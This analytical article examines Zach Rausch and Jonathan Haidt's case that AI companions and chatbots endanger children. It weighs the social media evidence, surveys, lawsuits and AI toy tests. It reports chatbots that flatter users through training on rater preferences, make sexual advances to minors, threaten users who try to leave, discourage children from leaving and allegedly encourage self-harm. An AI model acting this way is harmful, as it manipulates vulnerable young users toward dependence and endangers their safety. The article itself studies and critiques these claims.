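# Zach Rausch's argument that AI companions and chatbots endanger children and adolescents

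## Who Zach Rausch is and the social media argument he starts from

Zach Rausch is a researcher at New York University's Stern School of Business who studies how phones, social media and, lately, AI chatbots affect children and adolescents. He works with the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Since August 2025 the two have argued that society is repeating the mistake it made with social media by allowing chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and that these chatbots may do more damage. Their argument is based on an earlier one about social media, which Rausch helped develop and other researchers dispute.

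In *About the After Babel Substack*, Haidt calls Rausch his chief researcher and the editor of After Babel, the newsletter on technology and society that Haidt and his team write. The Tech and Society Lab at NYU Stern lists Rausch as its managing director. According to the Child Mind Institute's *Zach Rausch, MS*, he earned a master's degree in psychological science at the State University of New York at New Paltz, and worked in wilderness therapy and at the Center for Humane Technology, a group that criticizes how tech companies compete for attention. He started as Haidt's research assistant and became lead researcher for Haidt's bestseller *The Anxious Generation* (2024). With Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge, he also curates long public documents that collect studies for and against their view. Rausch publishes some essays alone, but his texts on AI either carry Haidt's name as well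 or introduce a guest's essay, so it is seldom possible to tell whether a claim comes from him or from Haidt.

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company builds or markets as a friend, partner or confidant, like those on Character.AI and Replika. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is an AI system made for many tasks, but people can also use it as a companion without any change to the product. For example, a fourteen-year-old who opens ChatGPT for help with an essay can stay to talk about a falling-out with a friend. Engagement, an idea that carries over from social media, means how long and how often people use a product. A company whose income depends on that use has a reason to increase it. Sycophancy, which enters the discussion only with chatbots, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when what it says is false or harmful.

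### From play to the phone

The social media argument starts with a change in how children spend their time. *Panic First, Evidence Later* (Grimes and Ohakpougwu, 2026) opposes the book but clearly states its thesis, that a "phone-based childhood" replaced a "play-based" one between roughly 2010 and 2015, and that this was the primary cause of a crisis of anxiety, depression, self-harm and suicide among adolescents, especially girls. Rausch gives parents part of the blame. He told the Washington Examiner that adults have been "overprotecting kids in the real world, but underprotecting them online". The book therefore blames both lost freedom outdoors and the phone, but the later essays on evidence deal almost entirely with the phone.

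Haidt also objects that social life moved onto platforms run by a few firms whose business models pushed them to maximise engagement, and that little stopped these firms from reaching children. US law on children's online privacy sets its age limit at 13, but nobody checks ages, so the limit keeps few children out. A plaintiff known as KGM, who sued Meta and Google in Los Angeles, had opened her accounts before that age, and part of the companies' defence was that this was her fault.

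Harm then follows in two ways. One is displacement, in which a technology replaces time or closeness with other people. The Child Mind Institute's *Freeing the "Anxious Generation" From the Harms of a Phone-Based Childhood*, an announcement for a talk by Rausch, describes phones as "portals in their pockets" that call young people away from those nearby. The other is what Haidt and Rausch call direct harm: cyberbullying, sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), and feeds that push content about suicide or eating disorders. They reserve "indirect harm" for depression and anxiety that build up over time. A child cannot easily escape by quitting alone, because her friends continue their social life on the platform without her. NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment* calls this a "collective action trap."

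The last step in the argument is that society acted too late. Australia raised the minimum age for social media accounts to 16 only in 2025. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable on 25 March 2026, a day after a New Mexico jury found against Meta. By then, according to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, France, the United Kingdom and others had enacted age limits or were preparing them. If Haidt and Rausch are right about when the damage began, all of this came more than a decade later.

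### What the evidence consists of

In *Mountains of Evidence* (After Babel, January 2026), Haidt and Rausch separate two questions that people often conflate. The "product safety question" is whether ordinary use of social media exposes young people to unreasonable risk today. The "historical trends question" is whether social media's spread in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression, anxiety and self-harm that soon followed. They argue that parents and legislators need an answer only to the first.

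The distinction is useful, and the evidence addresses one of the two questions much more than the other. Haidt and Rausch assembled it for a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, an annual survey of national well-being, and retold it for general readers in April 2026 in After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*. There they present seven lines of evidence, as if in a civil trial. Three are testimony: surveys of young people, surveys of the parents, teachers and clinicians around them, and the companies' internal documents. The other four are academic research: surveys taken at a single moment, studies that follow the same people over time, randomised experiments, and natural experiments. A further essay, *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe For Teens*, by Nathan Witkin, Carmen Lim, Rausch and Haidt, appeared in After Babel on 23 September 2026. It is subtitled as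 an answer to those who call the whole concern a moral panic, and its opening, reproduced in Reletter's *After Babel* listing, cites the same mixture of academic studies, parents' testimony and company documents.

The case is strongest on direct harms. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous seven days, and 10.8% reported bullying. The usual worry about correlation barely applies here, since a child who reports an advance on Instagram is describing where it happened. Haidt and Rausch's extrapolation from the 13% figure is weaker. They write that it would imply about 5.7 million American adolescents receiving unwanted advances in any given week. That would require some 44 million users, but the United States has only roughly 13 million people aged 13 to 15, so the survey's age group would yield at most about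 1.7 million.

It is harder to show that social media causes depression and anxiety. Haidt and Rausch rely on a study by Kelly and colleagues (2019), who analysed 10,904 fourteen-year-olds in the UK Millennium Cohort Study. Depression, by the study's criteria, was roughly twice as common among those who used social media for five or more hours a day as among those who used it for less than an hour. For girls the ratio was 2.65. This association doesn't establish the cause, since depressed teenagers may retreat to their phones, or neglectful parenting may produce both the long hours and the low mood.

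Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning who cuts down. Burnell and colleagues (2025) pooled 32 of them in a meta-analysis. For sustained reductions in use, the average gain in well-being was about g = 0.22, where g is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within them. This means the average person who cut down would score about as well as someone at the 59th percentile of those who did not. Haidt and Rausch point out that estimates for the effect of childhood maltreatment on depression and anxiety are about the same size, at 0.22 and 0.25.

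That comparison is open to some doubt. The participants were mostly young adults rather than children, and most of the studies lasted a week or two. Participants also cannot be blinded to whether they have given up social media, so some of the improvement may come from expecting it. A small improvement in self-reported mood after two weeks is a different kind of effect from the lasting harm of an abusive childhood, even if the effect sizes match. One reasonable reply is that experiments on isolated individuals may understate the benefit, because they cannot capture what would happen if a whole school quit together. But the 32 experiments do not test that prediction.

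Haidt and Rausch rely heavily on Meta's own research, but their two essays describe it differently. Under the code name Project Mercury, Meta and the research firm Nielsen asked a group of users to deactivate Facebook and Instagram for a month. Haidt and Rausch date the project to 2019 in their January essay and to 2020 in their April one. More importantly, they quote a result that people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, which they attribute to pilot tests in January but present as the finding of the experiment in April. On the Nielsen study, they quote a Meta researcher only about a "causal impact on social comparison", meaning how much people measure themselves against others. That is still awkward for Meta, whose chief executive has told the Senate that the evidence is correlational, but it shows less than the April essay suggests.

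The two remaining lines of evidence help somewhat. In a sample of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy social media use predicted later increases in symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, so the use at least came before the increases. The natural experiments compare regions of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that got broadband at different times. Mental health worsened where broadband arrived, most of all among young women and girls. These studies come closest to showing an effect on whole populations. But broadband also brings games, pornography and late-night video, and the design does not easily separate their effects from those of Instagram.

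### The dispute with other researchers

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature* in 2024 and became its best-known critic. Columbia Journalism Review quotes her as saying that the book's story is "not supported by science" and that researchers should avoid "making up stories by simply looking at trend lines". She argued that two things that both rise after 2012 may be unrelated, and said that she and many colleagues had looked for the conclusive links the book suggests. In a 2026 TED talk, which Techdirt, a site openly hostile to Haidt, excerpts with approval, she added that teenage violence, drinking and pregnancy have fallen to historic lows over the past twenty years. Those declines count against the idea that teenagers are doing worse in general, but they do not change the figures on depression.

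Haidt answered the review within weeks in After Babel, and two days later Rausch followed with an essay arguing that changes in stigma and reporting cannot explain the decline in girls' mental health. Their fuller reply to the charge that the evidence is only correlational is the research described above. They add that researchers using a large American study of adolescent development found that earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later social media use, as one would expect them to if unhappy children were simply turning to social media. They concede that other studies find influence in both directions.

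Much of the disagreement is about how large the effect is. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* describes a well-known 2019 analysis of more than 350,000 adolescents, in which digital technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in well-being, about as much as eating potatoes. Haidt and Rausch object that such analyses combine email with Instagram, general well-being with depression, and boys with girls. They say the risk no longer looks trivial when researchers look specifically at heavy social media use and depression in girls. This objection is fair if researchers choose the comparison in advance, but they can fool themselves if they choose it after seeing which part of the data looks worst.

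The two sides' numbers can be put on one scale. An effect of 0.22 between two groups of equal size explains only about 1.2% of the variation in the outcome, while explaining 0.4% of the variation corresponds to an effect of about 0.13. One figure comes from surveys and the other from experiments, so they do not measure the same thing. Even so, they are a good deal closer than talk of potatoes on one side and child maltreatment on the other suggests.

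The experiments don't settle it either, because researchers disagree about how to combine their results. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled reduction experiments in 2024 and found no statistically significant effect. After Babel's *Responses to Skeptics* lists three essays against that analysis, two of them by Rausch and Haidt, who argue that its errors all lean towards a finding of no effect. They now cite a later, more favourable result from Burnell and colleagues.

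The strongest objection is to the historical claim that social media caused the rise in problems such as depression among adolescents. In *Social Media Is Harming Young People*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that the harm is widespread enough to show up in figures for whole populations. Techdirt's *Free Speech Experts* reports that the US National Academies reviewed the literature in 2024 and concluded that it did not support such a claim. A large Manchester study of teenagers, which prompted Platformer's article, found no effect that its methods could detect, and Cotton and Gleeson (2026), in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, still saw only a weak link in November. Haidt and Rausch answer that if a product harms even a modest share of its users, and nearly every adolescent uses it for hours a day, it must harm millions. This is a good argument that many children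 are being harmed, but a weaker one that social media caused the rise, because some of those children might have experienced bullying or depression for other reasons in 2005. Haidt and Rausch's own wording wavers on this point. The January essay describes the chapter's answer to the historical question as "yes", but elsewhere says the evidence "suggests (though does not prove)" it.

Rausch described the dispute to Fortune as "a normal academic debate". He allowed that he and Haidt may be "somewhat wrong" about how much of the change their theory explains, but insisted that it explains a substantial part. Haidt has recently been working with a sceptic, Jeff Hancock, who thinks social media is one of many contributing factors. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) announces an independent survey of the harms teenagers encounter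 on each platform. Haidt and Hancock agree that reliable independent data are lacking. It is striking that Haidt signed this piece in December, having co-written in January that "the evidence is in".

Questions about money and motive have also complicated the argument. Court documents released in October 2026 show that Meta tried to stir up academic opposition to Haidt. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, boyd (2026) replies that many of the scholars who disagree with him, including her, knew nothing of Meta's effort. Unless someone shows otherwise, the criticisms have to be judged on the data.

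The case against chatbots gets much of its urgency from this argument about social media. Nobody has fifteen years of data on children who grew up with AI companions, so Haidt and Rausch argue from precedent that waiting for proof does harm, and that one generation has already suffered it. How much harm that generation suffered depends on the historical question, which is the least secure part of their case. Their argument about product safety holds up better. Companies that depended on engagement had nearly unrestricted access to children, and they kept their products on the market while their own staff recorded harm. A reader who agrees with Odgers about the trend lines can still find this a good reason to examine the next product closely, though it provides no estimate of how much harm that product will do.

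## August 2025: how chatbots are said to win and hold a child's attachment

On 6 August 2025, After Babel published Mandy McLean's guest essay *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*, with an introduction signed by Haidt and Rausch. A second guest essay, Kristina Lerman and David Chu's *Artificial Intimacy*, followed on 14 August, again with a joint introduction. Almost all the explanations of how a chatbot could win a child's attachment come from the guest writers.

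In the first introduction, Haidt and Rausch say they know what happened when companies got unregulated access to children, and that business models built on engagement lead to widespread addiction. They also say they know that children need a lot of time with friends in person, away from screens and adults, and that excitement about a technology's early benefits can hide its long-term damage. But they say "we don't yet know" how AI companions will shape emotional development. The claims they say they know concern companies, earlier technology or childhood in general, and none is a finding about chatbots.

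They add that many of the companies behind social media are now building chatbots. This is true of Meta and of X, whose users can talk to the companions in Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. But the guest essays draw mainly on Character.AI and Replika, which came from start-ups that had never run a social network, so Meta's record is weaker evidence about those two chatbots.

In the second introduction, Haidt and Rausch ask whether AI friends, therapists and sex partners will rescue young people from loneliness or make them more solitary, and whether these relationships will help them develop relationship skills or warp their development further. They don't answer, but they clearly expect the worse outcome in both cases. They write that life has been moving onto screens since the 1980s, that social skills seem to have declined and loneliness to have grown, and that AI companions are a "quantum leap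 in intensity". They also say the move onto screens drew in boys especially, whereas their case on social media and depression is mostly about girls.

Two better-known academics have also each written an essay on AI companions for After Babel: Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, and Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has studied people's attachments to computers for decades.

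### Emotional offloading

McLean taught high school, earned a doctorate in education and started a company that uses AI to analyse classroom discussions. She builds on the idea of cognitive offloading, the habit of handing mental work to a machine, and uses "emotional offloading" to mean turning to a chatbot for the comfort and support people used to seek from one another. A teenager who has had a bad day can get sympathy from a chatbot at any hour, for as long as she wants, without giving anything back. McLean grants that this can feel like a lifeline to someone who is isolated or ashamed. But she argues that people learn empathy and how to settle a quarrel through awkward dealings with others who have needs of their own. She worries that a teenager who relies on chatbots will get less of this practice and may start to find real friends dull or frustrating.

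For this to harm a generation, many teenagers would have to confide in chatbots, and doing so would have to harm their relationships with other people. On the first point, McLean cites *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Robb and Mann surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

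The 72% may be too high. Michael Robb, the group's head of research, told Education Week that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with models such as ChatGPT, though he thought the true number was probably still large (Klein, 2025, *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*). The questionnaire's instructions were to leave out homework helpers but to count ChatGPT or Claude if used "as companions", and a 13-year-old could easily misunderstand that distinction.

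Other answers in the survey come closer to what McLean means. Only 12% of teenagers said they used companions for emotional or mental health support, and 9% as a friend or best friend. A third of users, or about a quarter of all teenagers, had at some point taken something important or serious to a companion instead of a person, and about half of these had done so only once or twice. Emotional offloading in McLean's sense therefore seems to involve between an eighth and a quarter of American teenagers, which is still millions of people but far below 72%.

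McLean also reports that nearly a third found chatting with an AI at least as satisfying as talking to a person. Robb and Mann calculated that figure, 31%, from all 1,060 respondents, including the 28% who had never used a companion and whose answers are therefore hard to interpret.

In Common Sense Media's survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with real friends than with companions, 13% spent about equal time and 6% spent more time with the companions. The group's founder, James Steyer, speaks of "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines" in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), but the survey does not support this, at least not yet. It can't rule out displacement either, since a teenager may spend more time with friends than with companions and still see her friends less than before.

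McLean's other evidence on displacement comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. McLean reports that 8% said the companion displaced their relationships with people, and that this rose to 13% among those in crisis. She leaves out that 23% of the main group said Replika stimulated their human relationships and that 69% reported neither effect. The group "in crisis" was 30 people who said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, so 13% is four people. In the same group, 37% reported stimulation.

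The omission matters because the study's findings as a whole tend to count against the point McLean cites it for. But they are also weak evidence for the opposite view. Students who had used the app for over a month were likely to be the ones who liked it, and they were reporting its effects on themselves. The data also date from late 2021, when Replika included scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. The experience of satisfied adults using that product is a poor guide to how Character.AI affects a 13-year-old.

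### How attachment earns money

McLean thinks the business model explains why companies would build products that encourage this. Most companion apps are "freemium", so anyone can start without paying. The free version may have slow replies, message limits, or a character that forgets what the user told it last week. These annoyances hardly matter until the user grows attached and they start to interrupt a relationship. The company then offers a subscription that removes them. According to Character.AI, users who sent a first message went on to spend an average of over two hours on the platform. Longer conversations also give a company more personal data. Character.AI's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose personal information to advertising and analytics providers.

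McLean does not mention how this differs from the social media business. A platform funded by advertising earns more with each extra hour of scrolling. A subscriber pays the same fee for one hour or fifty, and each hour adds to the company's computing bill. The company therefore gains from making users attached enough to subscribe and keep paying, but not necessarily from maximizing their hours. This may be no better for a child, since her attachment is what makes the irritations profitable.

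Attachment did not make Character.AI a sound business, either. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company had serious trouble with revenue. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

### Emotional mirroring and the training behind it

Lerman, a professor of informatics at Indiana University, and Chu, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, attribute people's attachment to chatbots to emotional mirroring. The chatbot matches the mood the user expresses, responding to sadness with sympathy, to good news with celebration and to anger with defensiveness or anger. Between people, mirroring helps infants bond with their caregivers and couples grow close. Lerman and Chu argue that a program can trigger the same response in us without feeling anything.

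They trace this ability to training. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it written by people consoling or arguing with one another, and picks up emotional fluency from it. Developers then ask human raters to compare replies. They use these comparisons to build a reward model, which scores replies by how much raters would probably like them, and adjust the chatbot to favor replies that score higher. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, can produce sycophancy if raters prefer agreement to correction.

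An invented example shows how a mild preference can turn into a strong habit. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that her best friend ignored her at lunch. The chatbot could reply that she is right to be hurt and deserves better friends, or it could sympathise but ask whether the friend might have had a bad morning. Raters prefer the first, validating reply 60% of the time. In the standard preference model, the odds of choosing one reply over another equal *e* raised to the difference between their rewards, so the validating reply's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

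Training then pushes the chatbot towards the validating reply. The size of the shift depends on the penalty developers set for drifting away from the original model. If the original model gave the two replies equally often, full training with a penalty weight of 1 would bring the validating reply to 60%, the same as the raters' preference. With a weight of 0.1, the odds would become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1. The girl would then get the validating reply about 98% of the time, even though four raters in ten preferred the other one.

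Training on raters' preferences rewards candour if raters prefer candour, so it doesn't have to produce sycophancy. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the essay, goes too far in calling emotional entanglement an "inevitable byproduct" of such training. It didn't compare chatbots that had this training with chatbots that hadn't, and the mirroring could come partly from the text the chatbots first learned from, in which people also mirror one another.

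Chu and colleagues collected screenshots of conversations that people had posted on Reddit forums about companions in 2022 and 2023. They extracted over 30,000 short dialogues, averaging about five turns, and used software to score each turn for emotions such as joy and anger. The chatbots' emotions followed the users' more closely than in randomly paired conversations. The link was strongest for joy, where a one-point rise in the user's score went with a rise of about a third of a point in the chatbot's reply. For anger, the rise was about a ninth of a point, and the chatbots expressed less anger overall than the users. The chatbots did mirror their users, but less closely than in the essay, which describes bots that match every mood. The study also had no comparison with human friends, so it can't establish whether a chatbot mirrors more than a friend would.

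According to the essay, more than a quarter of the dialogues contained serious forms of harm. The exact figure, 26.78%, is the share of dialogues in which OpenAI's moderation software gave at least one turn a high score for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm. Such software flags a murder in a fantasy story as well as a threat. Users produced more of the flagged language in the opening turn, but from the second turn on the chatbots produced more of it in every category except self-harm. Chu and colleagues also found that chatbots played along with 60 to 70% of extreme sexual and violent messages and seldom refused. Another AI model classified those replies, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 61% of the time.

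None of this shows what share of ordinary conversations turn harmful, because people chose what to post on Reddit, and they are more likely to share a shocking chat than a boring one about homework. Chu and colleagues say that their sample overrepresents extreme exchanges, while the After Babel essay says only that the excerpts may not capture the full range. The sample is also not a sample of children. The forums' users appeared younger and more often male than users of forums about human relationships, but the researchers inferred this from which other forums the users visited and did not know anyone's age.

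McLean cites *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 adults, whose average age was about 40. She accurately describes it as a randomised trial that found heavier use went with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less time with other people. But the amount of use was not randomised, which a reader could easily miss. The researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned the form of the chat (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). Participants chose how much longer to talk. Those who talked longest did end up lonelier, even after adjustment for how lonely they had been at the start, but something else in their lives that month could have caused both the heavier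 use and the loneliness.

The factors that Fang and colleagues did randomise give McLean's argument less support. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used the engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed. These differences were small, and they come from an analysis that adjusts for time spent, which was itself affected by whether people used voice or text. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

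Newer data on children also don't show whether AI use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to AI use. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, found that 54% of those who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The report acknowledges that lonely children may be going to AI for support. McLean also acknowledges that most of the research she cites is about adults or older teenagers, and that nobody knows how these patterns play out in children and younger teenagers.

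### What the companies let children reach

The evidence about what the companies allowed is firmer. McLean tested Character.AI herself, first with an account that gave her age as 18. The first character the app recommended had nearly 600,000 interactions. It made physical advances after she had typed almost nothing, and became threatening when she tried to leave. The next recommendation, with more than 1.5 million interactions, simulated sexual coercion. Two more characters belittled her. She then opened a second account with the birthdate of a 13-year-old. The character that had simulated coercion was no longer available, but she could still have the same chats with the other three.

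One adult's experiment shows that the app's age filter let through a character that had ignored a user's wish to stop, but it cannot show how often children had such conversations. The test also complicates the theory of mirroring, because a character that insults someone who has barely typed a word isn't reflecting her mood or flattering her. Users write many of Character.AI's characters, and some of the appeal may be the drama of a difficult person, as in a soap opera. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, according to Robb's later presentation of *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*.

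The following week, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of about 200 pages that set rules for the company's chatbots. After Babel responded on 22 August with Mock (2025), *Meta’s AI Companion Policy Is Outrageous*. The rules allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations, and one example of an acceptable response was a romantic reply to a user who mentions being in high school. Meta's legal and public policy teams and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that Meta had removed them, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. Casey Mock answers that Meta withdrew no product and did not publish the revised rules, so outsiders have no way to check.

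Haidt and Rausch say they know that such companies cannot be trusted to make their products safe for children, and the Meta document is the best support for this in the August essays. It shows that a social media company put the permission in writing and that senior staff approved it. It does not show how often the chatbots behaved this way, and Mock's claim that Meta did it to raise revenue is his inference. Mock is also careless with the Common Sense survey. He writes that a third of teenage users prefer their companion to human relationships, but the survey found that 10% of teenagers found the conversations more satisfying than those with friends.

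### The lawsuits against Character.AI

McLean's central case is Sewell Setzer III, a boy from Orlando, Florida, who began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after his fourteenth birthday. According to the lawsuit, he became withdrawn, gave up basketball and fell asleep in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and suggested less screen time. None of them knew that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. He used his school snack card to pay for the $9.99 subscription, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her. He died by suicide in February 2024.

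This story includes nearly everything McLean fears, from the attachment the boy's parents could not see to the payment that kept it going. But it is one family's account, from a legal complaint, of a boy who was struggling in several ways, and no court has tested whether the chatbot caused his death. McLean herself calls such cases "relatively rare".

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company in October 2024. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) follows the case through the court records. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also held that the app counts as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expresses. These rulings mattered beyond this family because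 they let a claim of harm by a chatbot proceed much like a claim about a faulty car.

The case never went to trial. In January 2026 the parties agreed in principle to settle on undisclosed terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court closed the case but gave them 90 days to finish the settlement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). On 15 October 2026 the plaintiffs dismissed the suit with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again. Three other family suits against the company ended the same way that month, including one from Texas that McLean describes, in which a chatbot allegedly turned a 17-year-old autistic boy against his parents. Moen writes that, as of late October, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

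In a complaint made public in fuller form in October 2026, Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, notes that the company has since added safety measures and that he could not reproduce the behaviour. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October and is looking for a buyer under court supervision. Three days later, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced that 40 attorneys general were seeking protections for children and consumers in any sale of the business or its assets. They raised the company's privacy practices as well as its safety record, and a buyer may want what children confided to its characters.

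## November 2025: the case for giving children no AI companions

The fullest statement of the argument is After Babel's *Don’t Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, which appeared on 24 November 2025, as families were starting to buy Christmas presents. It carries the names of both Haidt and Rausch, although the central advice begins "my message to parents", so one of them presumably drafted that part. In August the two had left most of the explaining to guest writers. Now they made the case themselves, and it runs roughly as follows:

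1. Some of the companies that pushed social media on children are now building chatbots and presenting them as friends, confidants and therapists.
2. Engagement is still the business model.
3. Chatbots have already had sexualised exchanges with children, given dangerous advice and encouraged suicidal users.
4. Nobody can fully explain why the models behave as they do.
5. Scientists often take decades to agree that a technology does harm.
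6. We should therefore assume that a technology which radically alters childhood is harmful until someone shows it to be safe.

Haidt and Rausch conclude that parents should give children no AI companions or AI toys. They recommend ordinary toys, sports equipment and experiences with other people instead.

Haidt and Rausch are right to write "some" in the first step rather than the "many" used in August, because OpenAI, whose chatbot features in the essay's most disturbing example, did not begin as a social media company. Their support for the claim about engagement is weaker. They cite Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children, which show what Meta would tolerate but not how it makes money from chatbots.

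### AI toys

Eleven days before the essay, a consumer group published a safety test of such toys. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with chatbots inside and checked them for inappropriate content, features that encourage long use or emotional investment, privacy and parental controls. One toy could not hold an internet connection. The other three were a stuffed rocket marketed for ages 3 to 12, a small robot for ages 5 to 10, and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear whose maker, FoloToy, gave no age range.

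Kumma did worst of the three toys. Combs (2025) reports that it explained how to light a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes. It also introduced sexual ideas that the testers had not raised, so leading questions can't explain everything it said. Two of the toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. All three had a paid subscription or were about to get one, which supports the claim about incentives better than Meta's rules do.

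The testers were adults, they tried only three toys, and the answers changed from one conversation to the next, so parents can't infer from the results how often a child would encounter such content. But even one bad failure in a teddy bear on public sale shows that its maker had not checked it properly. FoloToy changed the bear after an internal safety audit.

Kumma ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, though OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that its policies require other companies to keep minors safe and that it monitors for violations. Murray and colleagues reasonably ask why OpenAI lets toymakers offer young children something it won't offer them itself. The arrangement resembles the age limit on social media, which was also largely unenforced.

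A company can fix a bear that talks about matches, but no fix would answer a different objection from Haidt. "This is not even about the content," he told Fortune (2025) in April, arguing, as McLean did later, that children need practice with real people who are frustrating. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a child advocacy group, makes a similar point in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), saying that AI toys may displace time with people and play that uses all the senses. If they are right, even a toy that never said anything inappropriate would be bad for a child. Finding out would take years of research on children's development, and as Murray and colleagues note, it is too early for such studies to exist.

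This also means Haidt disagrees with one of the guest essays he and Rausch recommend. Gaia Bernstein wants lawsuits and regulation to push companies towards designs that protect adolescents, which makes sense only if a companion could be safe enough for them.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The essay's most serious evidence is a message from ChatGPT to a young man in his last conversation before his suicide. ChatGPT is a general chatbot, but the essay's advice to parents is about companions and toys. A parent who followed it literally would not buy a talking bear but could leave ChatGPT on the family laptop. Haidt and Rausch seem to want readers to be wary of both, since they write of "AI chatbots and companions" together, but they never say whether a 14-year-old may use ChatGPT for homework.

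One of the lawsuits against OpenAI suggests why the line between AI companions and other chatbots is hard to draw. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that it later became a philosophy mentor to him and contributed to his suicide in April 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court has tested these claims, but if they are accurate, a homework tool became a confidant without anyone buying a companion.

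The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, filed the best-known suit. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among a group of cases from several California counties. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, from lawyers on the families' side, says the group concerns GPT-4o, which also powered the teddy bear. The cases involve adults as well as minors, and Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court is handling them together. He approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits.

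Most of them accuse OpenAI of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Strict liability applies to products, and a maker can owe damages for a defective one even if it took reasonable care. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but her ruling does not bind a California court. If OpenAI wins this point, the families can still try to prove negligence, which is harder. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the families do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

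Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, find that many of the states' claims resemble those against Meta. The states treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI meant to make users dependent, and they accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Haidt and Rausch could fairly take this as a sign that others also see a repeat of social media. The similarity does not show that the two technologies do the same harm, since lawyers who have just won a settlement from Meta have good reason to reuse their arguments.

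### Unpredictable models and intelligent aliens

Haidt and Rausch are right that nobody writes a chatbot's behaviour line by line, as a programmer does for a spreadsheet. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and researchers can trace only part of what results. Haidt and Rausch give this as a second reason, besides engagement, why chatbots keep doing harm. A lack of explanation can't cause harm, but it does mean a company cannot promise the harm won't happen again.

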